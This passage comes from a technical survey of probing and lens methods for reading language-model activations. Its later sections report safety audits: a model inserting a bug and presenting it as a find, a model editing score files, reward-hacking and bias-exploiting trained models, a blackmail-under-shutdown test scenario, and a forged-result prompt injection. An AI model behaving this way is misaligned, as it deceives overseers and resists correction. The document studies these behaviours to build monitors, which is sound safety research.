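so the norm grows unless u points far enough against h. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that u often leans the same way as h, which is natural because the layer calculates u from h. StefanHex and TurnTrout suspect that growth also gives the model a way to discard old information, because writing over it with larger vectors is easier than cancelling it exactly.

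In the usual transformer design, each attention and feed-forward step takes a rescaled copy of the residual stream as input. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) sets out this design in equations. If all the stream's components grow by the same factor, the rescaling largely cancels that growth, so a larger norm does not by itself make a feature easier for later layers to use.

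The simplest correction is to divide the gap between the classes by the spread within them:

separation = (m₊ − m₋) / s

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average scores of the two classes and s is the standard deviation within a class. If deceptive examples average 1.0 and honest ones 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the separation is 2. Multiplying every score by 4.1 changes the averages to 4.1 and 2.46 and the standard deviation to 0.82, but the separation is still 2. The AUROC doesn't change either, because the scores stay in the same order.

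This correction assumes that growth multiplies all examples at a layer by about the same number. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) supports this assumption, reporting that norms within a layer varied little between prompts in seven models. Plotting the cosine instead would also remove the growth, but if a late layer adds the same large vector to every example, all the cosines can shrink even though the classes are as easy to separate as before.

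Researchers who average activations over tokens should leave out the first token. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, where the tokeniser automatically puts a start marker in first position, that token's norm peaks at 310 times the usual size at layer 2. At that size, it would contribute about three quarters of the total norm in an average over a 100-token prompt. The start marker also carries no information about the label, because it is the same for every prompt and comes before all the content.

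### Picking the best layer

Reporting the highest point of a curve flatters the result, because the maximum of many noisy numbers is usually higher than any one of them would be on average. Suppose a test set has 50 examples per class and the activations contain no information about the label. The standard deviation of the AUROC is then

√((50 + 50 + 1) / (12 × 50 × 50)) ≈ 0.058

On average, the largest of 32 independent, normally distributed values lies about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. If the 32 layers were independent and none carried any signal, the best layer would therefore have an average AUROC of 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.058, or about 0.62.

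In a real network, each layer adds a little to a vector that it mostly passes on, so neighbouring layers share most of their noise and tend to score too high or too low together. If the 32 layers behaved like eight independent ones, the best score would average about 0.58. The bias is smaller than it would be with 32 independent layers, but the researcher usually doesn't know by how much.

Searching for the first layer with a signal has the same problem. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) defines a feature's onset as the first layer where probe accuracy reaches 60%. With 100 test examples and no signal, a single layer reaches that threshold by chance about 3% of the time, but at least one of 32 independent layers does so about 60% of the time. Requiring several consecutive layers to reach the threshold would help, but less than it might seem, because the noise in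 neighbouring layers is correlated.

The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of examples and report its score on another. Bajwa and Poesio chose their layer by cross-validation on the training data, before they tested the probe on other datasets. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) took the layer with the best validation AUROC on TriviaQA and tested it on two other datasets. Candidate layers also had to give a significant result on the TriviaQA test set, so only the scores on the other two datasets are fully independent of the choice.

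Another option is to choose the layer in advance. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* fixed the probe at 85% of each model's depth before testing whether a sycophancy probe could detect lying. This may miss the best layer, but it can't inflate the score.

Even a properly chosen layer may be only one of several equally good ones. In *Honesty Is a Race*, the best layer for one model was layer 29, with 90.4% accuracy. When the researchers ran a copy of the model on a second computing cluster, the best layer was 28, with 90.8%. Error bars make such ties visible. The Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty of an AUROC, gives a score of 0.84 from 100 examples per class a 95% interval of about ±0.06. Comparisons between layers are somewhat more precise because each layer is tested on the same examples, so the error bar for a comparison is best calculated on the difference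 in scores.

### Scores near the ceiling

In Bajwa and Poesio's deception sweep, the cross-validated AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and exactly 1.000 at layers 12 and 13. They chose the earliest layer with the highest score, which was layer 12.

The difference between 0.996 and 1.000 is tiny. Each fold had about 49 pairs, so its AUROC is based on about 2,400 comparisons between a deceptive and an honest example. A score of 0.996 means that about ten of these were wrong, which could happen if a single deceptive example ranked below ten honest ones. The data show that this contrast is easy to read in layers 11 to 20, but not which of those layers is best.

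Bajwa and Poesio's probes worked best at layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for recognising high-stakes situations, and they suggest that more complex behaviours are easiest to read at later layers. But the deception probe was also nearly perfect at layers 19 and 20. The sweep therefore supports the claim that deception became readable early, but is much weaker evidence about where it was most readable.

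A perfect score on familiar data is also a poor guide to performance on new data. At layer 12, the difference-in-means probe with averaged tokens had an AUROC of 0.992 on AI Liar, where the honest and deceptive answers use identical words, as in training. Its AUROC fell to 0.654 on Roleplaying, where the answers differ. Bajwa and Poesio suggest model size as one reason, since earlier work with a 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.964 on Roleplaying.

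Probes at different layers can perform about equally well on data similar to their training data but very differently on new data. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trained probes on cases where a model deceived without being told to. At five layers from 20 to 40, accuracy on similar cases stayed between 91% and 93%. When the model was instructed to deceive, the same probes scored 82% at layer 25 and 98% at layers 30 and 35. The contrast was even larger for the truth probes in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. Probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but from layers 4 to 10 they got negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. This error disappeared in the middle layers.

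When a curve is flat and close to 1, it helps to make the test harder, preferably with a dataset whose format differs from the training data. A high score at every layer is itself a warning. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.965 for deception at every layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, even when the probe was trained on lies about geography and tested on lies about science. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the prompt template that all the lies shared.

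### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe can do well by memorising, even on held-out data, if the same words turn up in both training and test sets. To measure how much this contributes, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, invented a task that a probe can only solve by memorising. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a verb. They defined selectivity as

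selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored about the same on the real task (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The network's high accuracy was therefore weaker evidence about what the layer represented.

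Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two main layers with an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. For the linear probe, the results in percent were:

| Source of the activations | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| First layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

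Probes on the first layer are slightly more accurate than probes on the second, which do hardly better than probes on a network that has learned nothing from context. But probes on the second layer are clearly more selective. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which is closer to the input, so probes there can rely on memorised words. The pattern was less clear for their second task, finding grammatical links between words, where one of the two probes was slightly less selective at the second layer (6.2 against 6.7).

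*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike real language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. Control accuracy then mostly measures how easily a probe can recognise words, which is only one way it might score well without the representation encoding the property being tested.

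Safety probes usually label whole prompts or answers, so the control has to test for a different shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help it solve the task when copied into another run. Activations early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gave every activation at the same position the same random label, which a probe could learn only by recognising the position. A second control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. Against this second control, all 50 main probes had positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

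The same design works for templates. A researcher who suspects that a harmfulness probe recognises templates can give each template a random label and measure how well a new probe learns these labels. The researcher can then shuffle the real labels within each template and compare the results.

High selectivity doesn't prove that the probe has found the right feature. Barez and colleagues go too far when they write that it indicates the representation genuinely encodes the target property. The question-mark detector described earlier ignores harm, but it would do no better than chance on shuffled labels, so its selectivity would be as high as possible. Control tasks test for memorisation, and only better examples can rule out a misleading cue.

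### Shuffled labels and other networks

Shuffling the labels and refitting the probe shows what accuracy to expect by chance. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this 200 times per layer for a probe that predicted which prompts would derail a 70-billion-parameter model. The probe's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 63% at layer 0 and 74% at layer 20, then levelled off between 83% and 87% from layer 36. From layer 16 onwards, accuracy was higher with the real labels than with any of the 200 shuffled sets. That gives a p-value of about 0.005 (1/201), the smallest that 200 shuffles can produce.

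With a small change, this test can also account for the search over layers. For each shuffle, the researcher uses the same shuffled labels at all layers, runs the whole sweep and records only the highest score. The real curve's peak has to exceed those highest scores. Each shuffled sweep has the same correlations between layers as the real one, so the researcher doesn't need to guess how many independent layers the network has.

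A comparison with another network is needed to tell whether the information comes from the model's processing or was already obvious in the prompt, because shuffling can't separate the two. An untrained network, like Hewitt and Liang's, shows how much a probe can get from the words and a random mixture of their context. A weaker trained model is a tougher comparison. *From Behavior to Mechanism* ran the same kind of probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that never produced the derailed responses, and the probe still reached 72%, apparently because the prompts behind those responses were more ambiguous. About 60% of the large model's advantage over guessing was therefore available from reading the prompt. The remaining 14 points could still partly reflect the larger model reading the same text better.

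Gilg and colleagues used a separate text-encoding model in the same way. When Gemma was acting as a normal assistant, both the text encoder's probe and the main probe scored harmless tasks higher than harmful ones. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the main probe's ranking reversed but the text encoder's did not. This difference is better evidence than a gap in accuracy because the two explanations predicted different results.

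### From AUROC to an alarm

A curve can pass all these checks and still point to a layer that makes a poor monitor. The AgentDecept probe from Zhang and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.979, but its detection rate was only 18.9% at a false-positive rate of 1%. This is possible because AUROC is the average detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, and the range below 1% makes up only a hundredth of that average. A probe that caught nothing below a false-positive rate of 1% and everything above it would have an AUROC of 0.99, but it would be useless to anyone who needed a false-positive rate of 0.5% or lower.

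Two probes with almost the same AUROC can therefore have very different detection rates. One of Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy probes had an AUROC of 0.976 on held-out examples of the kind it was trained on, slightly below the AgentDecept probe, and caught 86.2% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Two of their probes for high-stakes situations had AUROCs of 0.993 and 0.996, but caught 86.2% and 94.4%.

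The AgentDecept figures are rough because the test included only 37 deceptive runs. The 18.9% figure represents 7 of them, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 34%. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the probe caught all 37. Zhang and colleagues tested only layer 27 of the model they used to read the transcripts, so another layer might have done better.

Their false-positive rate also understates how often honest runs would be flagged, because they set it per turn of the conversation but counted detections per run. Benchmark runs averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms were independent from turn to turn, a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs at least once, and a rate of 2% would flag about 28%. Alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would make the true percentages lower, but a monitor that judges whole runs still needs a threshold based on the per-run false-positive rate.

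To choose a layer for monitoring, a researcher can plot each layer's detection rate at the false-positive rate the monitor must meet. Estimating this detection rate takes many more honest examples than estimating an AUROC. Bajwa and Poesio reported no detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate for test sets with fewer than 100 negative examples. Even with the 347 in their sycophancy test, only three or four examples determine the threshold.

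## Reading intermediate layers through the output vocabulary

A lens converts the activation at each layer into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the researcher reads the tokens with the highest scores. It needs no labels, whereas a probe can only find what its labels describe. For example, a probe for deception gives one number per layer, and an auditor could not learn from that number that the model had recognised a forged search result. Someone still has to interpret the tokens a lens produces, and the three main lenses can give three different lists for the same activation.

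### The logit lens

To produce its output, a language model rescales the last vector of the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token. The dot product of a row with the rescaled vector is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. The logit lens applies the same steps to the vector at layer l:

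softmax(W_U norm(h(l)))

Here norm is the rescaling. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the final vector equals h(l) plus everything the remaining layers add. The logit lens leaves those additions out, so it gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. It needs no training and takes one matrix multiplication per layer.

In GPT-2, on which nostalgebraist first tried the lens, the early predictions are often wrong but sensible. For example, after the fragment "aut" in the phrase "GPT-3, an autoregressive", the lens gives "oreceptor" at earlier layers and "oregressive" only at later ones.

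The lens works less well on other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers is often the token the model has just read, not a plausible next one. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens is also biased towards some tokens. Its average probabilities over a large sample of text differed from the model's final ones by around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from one family differed by only 0.0068 bits. A steady fall in the probability of "harmful" through the layers may therefore come from a shrinking bias in the lens, with no change in the model's assessment.

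One cause of these failures is that later layers may add roughly the same vector to every input, and the logit lens omits that vector. Another is the representational drift described earlier. Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, "safe" with output direction (1, 0) and "harm" with output direction (0, 1), and the state at a middle layer is (2, 0.5). If we ignore the rescaling, the logits are 2 and 0.5, and the logit lens gives "safe" a probability of e² / (e² + e^0.5), or 0.82.

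Now suppose the later layers swap the two coordinates. The final vector is (0.5, 2), and the model gives "harm" a probability of 0.82. A lens that makes the same swap before applying W_U also predicts "harm" at the middle layer. On a logit-lens trace, the top word would change from "safe" to "harm" at the layer that makes the swap, and a reader might conclude that the model's prediction had changed there.

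### The tuned lens

The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix A(l) and a constant vector b(l):

softmax(W_U norm(A(l) h(l) + b(l)))

In the two-token example, A(l) would learn the swap. The vector b(l) stands in for whatever the later layers add to every input. Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts A(l) and b(l) to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. This divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

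The original recipe used 250 training steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, the matrices A(l) would contain about 537 million numbers in total. Learning a new output matrix for every layer would require many more, because an output matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2 and over 250,000 in BLOOM), while A(l) has 4,096 rows.

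The tuned lens is much less biased than the logit lens and predicts text better. A tuned lens fitted to LLaMA 13B also worked about as well on conversations with Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, as one fitted to Vicuna directly. An auditor could therefore use one lens to compare a model before and after fine-tuning.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* also used the sequence of predictions across layers to detect prompt injections, which are instructions or false material planted in text to manipulate the model that reads it. Detection was often nearly perfect. The predicted words need not have described an attack, because the scores of a few words can carry a lot of unrelated information. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three vision-language models and asked whether a certain object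 was present. They tracked the tuned-lens scores of the top two answer tokens, in practice "Yes" and "No", across the layers. Probes trained on those two curves recovered much of the information in the full residual stream, including properties of the scene not mentioned in the question. A classifier trained on lens curves can therefore pick up misleading cues, just as an ordinary probe can.

The more basic difficulty with the tuned lens is that it is trained to match the final output. Training therefore rewards it for predicting what the later layers will compute, which is a fault when the goal is to find out what a layer contains.

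### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published a lens in July 2026 that measures its correction instead of training it to predict the output. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry gives how much one number in the final vector changes for a tiny change in one number at layer l. For each layer, they averaged these tables:

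J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(l, t)

The average runs over every token position t, every position t′ that is the same or later, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The lens is then

softmax(W_U norm(J(l) h(l)))

In the two-token example, the Jacobian of the swap is the swap itself, so the Jacobian lens also gives "harm" a value of 0.82. If J(l) left every vector unchanged, the formula would be the same as the logit lens formula.

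A table from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to mention a concept with how it uses the concept in that prompt. Averaging over many prompts leaves mostly the general tendency. Including later positions lets the lens find a concept that the model is likely to mention a few sentences later but not as the next word.

Measuring the slopes requires one backward pass (a calculation that runs from the output back through the layers) for each number in the residual stream, for every prompt. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) took about 11 hours on one NVIDIA A40 processor to fit the lens to a 9-billion-parameter model with 100 prompts. They estimate that the full 1,000 prompts would take about 110 hours. Fewer may be enough, since a lens fitted on only 10 prompts beat the other two lenses in tests by Gurnee and colleagues. After fitting, each reading requires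 one extra matrix multiplication per layer.

### Present contents and later computation

A small example shows why the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens can disagree. Suppose prompts about weapons have a strength of 2 along a "weapon" direction at layer 10, and other prompts have a strength of 0. Later layers pass this value on to the output unchanged. If it exceeds 1, they also add 3 to the score for "sorry", the first word of a refusal. For a prompt about weapons, the scores are:

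| Source | "weapon" | "sorry" | Top word and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's final output | 2 | 3 | "sorry", 0.73 |
| Tuned lens at layer 10 | 2 | 3 | "sorry", 0.73 |
| Jacobian lens at layer 10 | 2 | 0 | "weapon", 0.88 |

The tuned lens learns to score "sorry" at 1.5 times the weapon strength, which gives the correct score for both kinds of prompt. A tiny change to a strength of 0 or 2 doesn't cross the threshold, so the slope for "sorry" is zero and the Jacobian lens leaves it out. On a tuned-lens trace, the refusal would appear at layer 10, before the model has computed it.

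The Jacobian lens makes this separation less cleanly in practice. Real layers respond more smoothly than a threshold, so the slopes also reflect some later computation. An average slope can also miss an effect that only a large change would produce.

Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of their prompts required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" in the lower layers, and "Mars" and "red" higher up. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards.

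They then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each requiring an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts higher than the other lenses did on all six sets. Its advantage over the logit lens was small on two sets, including two-step factual questions, and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing on two sets, apparently because the next token there was only a full stop or a line break.

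The test counted a concept as found if it ranked highly at any layer, so it measures how many concepts each lens finds but not whether the lens finds them at the right depth. A concept may also remain in the stream until late layers, where the logit lens works well, so the test would understate the Jacobian lens's advantage in earlier layers.

The order reverses when the task is to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as its training would suggest, and the Jacobian lens is worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's advantage came almost entirely from the vector b(l), which is the same for every prompt, so good next-token prediction at those depths gave almost no information about the particular prompt.

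### Which layers give readable words

Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100, so each layer's number is its depth as a percentage. The Jacobian lens gives mostly noise up to about layer 38, concepts related to the task from there to about layer 92, and the next token in the last few layers.

In one example, Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly". At the fragment "ook", the middle layers gave "fruit" and "thinking", and "orange" was the top word over a range of layers. The final layers gave "edly", which completes the word.

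The middle layers can also contain an assessment of danger before the model starts its reply. A user wrote that all their pain was gone after taking Tylenol. At the word "is", layer 58 gave "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" when the stated dose was 8,000 mg, and "safely" and "safe" when it was 1,000 mg. Before chat training, the model gave "pain", "now" and "feels" at the same position for both doses.

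Several statistics change at about the same depths. For instance, the top word starts to persist from one token to the next near layer 38, and agreement with the model's next token rises steeply in the last few layers. But these statistics all come from the lens, so the boundary at layer 38 could be the point where the lens starts to work rather than a change in the model.

To check this without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' input vectors, varied the proportions, and measured where the resulting activation lay between those for the two pure countries. In early layers, the position shifted smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This suggests that something in the model does change there, but Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether earlier layers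 may also contain concepts that a better lens could name.

A missing word in the first third of a Jacobian-lens trace is therefore weak evidence that the feature is absent. Probes often detect features much earlier than the lens does. In Jayabahu's game with a secret bit, for example, a probe could read the bit perfectly by layer 4 of 42. A probe can use any direction that predicts the label, whereas the Jacobian lens finds only directions that tend to make the model produce a particular token.

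Even in the middle layers, those directions never account for more than 10% of the activation's variance, and typically about 25 of them are active at once. Some computations don't use them at all. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right column, which requires estimating the line's length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked for the length directly, it answered correctly and numbers did appear.

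### What the lens found in safety audits

The clearest safety result concerns a prompt injection. An automated auditor had Claude Opus 4.5 search for anything it was curious about, then returned forged results alleging that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. The model ignored the results and made up good news about interpretability instead. It would be hard to tell why from the reply alone, but the top words in the lens inside the forged text included "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison", which suggests that the model had recognised the results as an attack.

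Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to transcripts from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens gave "panic" at the comma where the plan changed and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception. In another, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens gave "manipulation" as it typed the false values. These selected examples show that such words can appear when the model plans or carries out a deception, but not how often the same words appear in transcripts without deception.

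**Evaluation awareness.** In one test scenario, a model with access to company email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". Throughout the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the directions for a set of words about artificial situations, and they ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model said in its reasoning that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs. The model still refused in most runs, often because it considered blackmail wrong whatever the situation.

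They also used the lens to compute a score, the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" minus that of 100 unrelated words, averaged over the middle layers. They compared this score with a separate method that trains a model to describe activations in sentences. Across 792 sampled positions, the score separated those the other method had flagged as silent evaluation awareness from the rest with an AUROC of 0.853. Rewriting test prompts to look like real use lowered the average score on all 11 sets of tests, but the drop was statistically clear on only eight.

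The score is far from usable as an alarm. The other method flagged only 198 of about 94,000 positions, so even a 5% false-positive rate would produce almost 4,700 false alarms. The other method's labels are also not ground truth.

Researchers trained the first of two misbehaving models on documents describing ways to cheat at coding tasks, then rewarded it in coding environments where it learned to cheat. On 40 ordinary coding requests, Gurnee and colleagues forced the response to start with "I" and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" among the top ten words in the readout at that token. These words were common in the misbehaving model and almost absent from a comparison model. Safety training reduced but didn't eliminate them.

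The words were already common after the model had read the documents, before it was rewarded for cheating, so they may partly reflect the documents' subject rather than an intention to deceive. The lens showed no such signal on requests unrelated to coding, which is consistent with the model misbehaving only on coding tasks.

In the second model, the hidden objective was to exploit known biases in the reward models that score answers during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. "Reward" or "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even for requests like "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for the comparison model, or for the misbehaving model when Gurnee and colleagues used the logit lens instead. But they knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have had to notice them in a list of mostly ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

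Tests with an automated investigator give some idea of how much the lens helps when no human chooses the words. The investigator judged 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. On four of them, it did about as well with the Jacobian lens as with the sentence-writing method. With the lens, it scored 4.5 out of 10 against 10.0 on a transcript about exploiting a reward, and 6.0 against 9.9 on one where the model unexpectedly replied in Russian. The comparison favored the sentence-writing method because the correct answers came from that method's own findings.

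Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the lens is sufficient. If a model can break lines at the right width without any number appearing in the lens, it might also carry out well-practised misbehaviour without any suspicious word appearing there.

### The outside review

An outside researcher wrote a largely favourable public review of the paper at Anthropic's request, and found the experiments on intermediate concepts the most convincing. In one, Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens gave "spider", a word found in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the lens directions for "spider" and "ant" in the activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected answer for 70% of 50 similar prompts.

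Swapping the concept took effect about 17 percentage points of depth earlier than swapping the answer directly, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs. If the concept swap worked only because the "ant" direction contains some of the direction for "6", both swaps should work at the same depth. The reviewer considered the difference good evidence against this explanation. In a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, however, the two kinds of swap were about equally effective for some prompts.

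The review's main technical objection is that averaging slopes over ordinary text gives noisy directions, even for concepts that have their own token. Someone reading a list of 25 words can ignore a few irrelevant ones, but the noise is more damaging in an intervention, because adding a noisy direction also adds its errors, and deleting one may remove only part of the concept.

The lens also cannot fully name concepts that don't have their own token. In the blackmail transcript, it could only give "black". Gurnee and colleagues built an alternative, the template lens, which covers about 12,700 whole words. For each word, Claude wrote passages that naturally led up to it. The word's template is the average activation at the end of those passages, minus the average for other words and corrected for correlations between the numbers in the activations. The template lens found "blackmail" in the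 same transcript, and in other tests it worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes gave the eventual answer too early, probably because its templates also come from moments when the model is about to produce the word.

The choice of tokeniser affects what an auditor can find. In Qwen, the reviewer's team found Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" at the end of ambiguous sentences. An English vocabulary may have no single token for that meaning, so an auditor could miss the same state in another model.

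The reviewer was most doubtful about interventions where the model then writes a long response, as in the blackmail test. Deleting the direction for "test" makes the model less likely to write that word. A model that has written that it is being tested will probably act accordingly, so the intervention might change behaviour just by keeping the model from writing this, without removing any earlier recognition of the test.

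The unmodified runs provide a rough check on this explanation. About 52 of their responses (29%) never called the scenario a test, and none of those attempted blackmail. If leaving out the sentence were enough to produce the 7% rate seen after the deletion, 52 independent runs would have only about a 2% chance of containing no attempts. So the deletion probably did more than suppress a sentence, but the size of the additional effect is unclear. The check is rough because the runs came from six prompts and so weren't independent, and those that didn't mention a test may differ in other ways. Deleting an equally large set of unrelated words would be a useful comparison.

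The reviewer recommended the lens for generating hypotheses about why a model acted as it did, but was less confident in using it to confirm them. This fits the prompt-injection case, where the word "injection" suggested an explanation that the transcript did not, and an auditor could then test that explanation by other means. An independent test on a model with a known hidden behaviour, described later, also supports this cautious use.

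### A failed replication on GPT-2

One independent researcher reported that the Jacobian lens does not work on GPT-2. In the small version, with 124 million parameters, it ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. In the medium version, it ranked the token higher at only one of 23 layers, 220th compared with 221st. Fitting it on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made little difference.

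This result conflicts with the original paper less than it seems. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, and they regard this as a strength. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so there was less to correct.

The second test is more of a challenge to the Jacobian lens. At layer 9 of the small model, the lens was worse by about 8 to 9 nats of log-probability at each of the next five positions, a very large gap, even though its average includes later positions and so might be expected to help it predict tokens further ahead. But neither test measured how well the lens finds unspoken intermediate concepts, which is its main purpose, and models this small may have few of them. The replication is good evidence that the Jacobian lens does not improve text prediction in GPT-2, but weak evidence about its use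 in a model thousands of times more capable of multi-step reasoning.

Leaving the first 32 tokens of each sequence out of the average when fitting the lens improved the typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, possibly because the first tokens have unusual activations. When the researcher set all but the largest 1% of the entries in J(l) to zero, the lens then beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but it did so by predicting commas, spaces and other common tokens, with only nine different top tokens across all 60 test prompts. A lens can score well on average rank even when its predictions hardly depend on the prompt, so it's worth reading the tokens it predicts before trusting the score.

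### What a lens score consists of

All three lenses end with the same step, a dot product with the token's row in W_U. A token has only one row, whatever it means in context, so a high score for "bug" doesn't show whether the model is representing an insect or a software fault. The same ambiguity affects the audits above, where "fake" appeared when a model recognised a forged search result, when it noticed an artificial scenario and when it planned a fabrication.

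He and colleagues developed Sparse Readout Prism to split such scores into parts. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of W_U, so that each row is approximately a sum of a few hundred shared features:

row = average row + Σ (weight × feature direction) + remainder

The token's score splits in the same way. Suppose the row for "bug" has a weight of 2 on an insect feature and 3 on a software feature, and the vector that the lens passes to W_U has strengths of 0.1 and 4 along those directions. The insect feature contributes 0.2 to the score and the software feature contributes 12.

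When Qwen3.5-2B read "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens scored "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect". The features accounted for 20.43 of this difference and the remainder for −0.06. The largest contributions came from features related to software defects. Across six models, the features gave the right sign and an error of less than half the original difference in 72% to 81% of cases, which was at least 8.9 percentage points better than the best simpler method for each model.

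To test whether the features distinguish meanings, He and colleagues used training sentences to choose eight features for each word sense, then used those features to classify new sentences. Accuracy, averaged over the senses, was between 80% and 92% in three models, compared with about 41% when they shuffled the sense labels. The test used ordinary ambiguous words, and nobody has yet shown that the method can separate the different uses of "fake" in an audit.

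### How the fitting text changes the words

The logit lens has no fitting data, but the other two depend on the text that researchers use to fit them. He and colleagues fitted Jacobian lenses on English text and on Chinese text, then applied both to identical activations from 80 prompts. For Ministral-3-8B, the top token differed in the following percentages of prompts:

| Lenses compared | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
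|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese | 100 | 85 | 66 | 64 |
| Two English fits | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Two Chinese fits | 10 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

Two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language nearly always agreed, so sampling noise cannot explain the gap between languages. Using 300 texts instead of 100 made little difference in a second model, Qwen3.5-9B. English and German lenses also disagreed, on up to 87% of prompts at one layer.

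Some of the disagreements are only translations. For a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, one lens gave "London" and the other gave the Chinese word for London, and the same feature contributed most to both scores. But across all cases where the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens, the same feature contributed most to both scores 44% of the time on Qwen and about 60% on Ministral. Many of the disagreements may therefore involve more than the language of the word.

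In the Jacobian lens paper, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a question in Chinese, found English words in the middle layers, and took this as evidence that the model carries out part of the computation in an English-like form. A lens fitted on Chinese text might have given Chinese words for the same activations, which weakens that conclusion. They also swapped the English directions for "big" and "long", and the Chinese answer changed accordingly, which is stronger evidence than the words alone. But the direction for an English word may overlap with the direction for its translation, so this result doesn't show which language, if any, the model was using.

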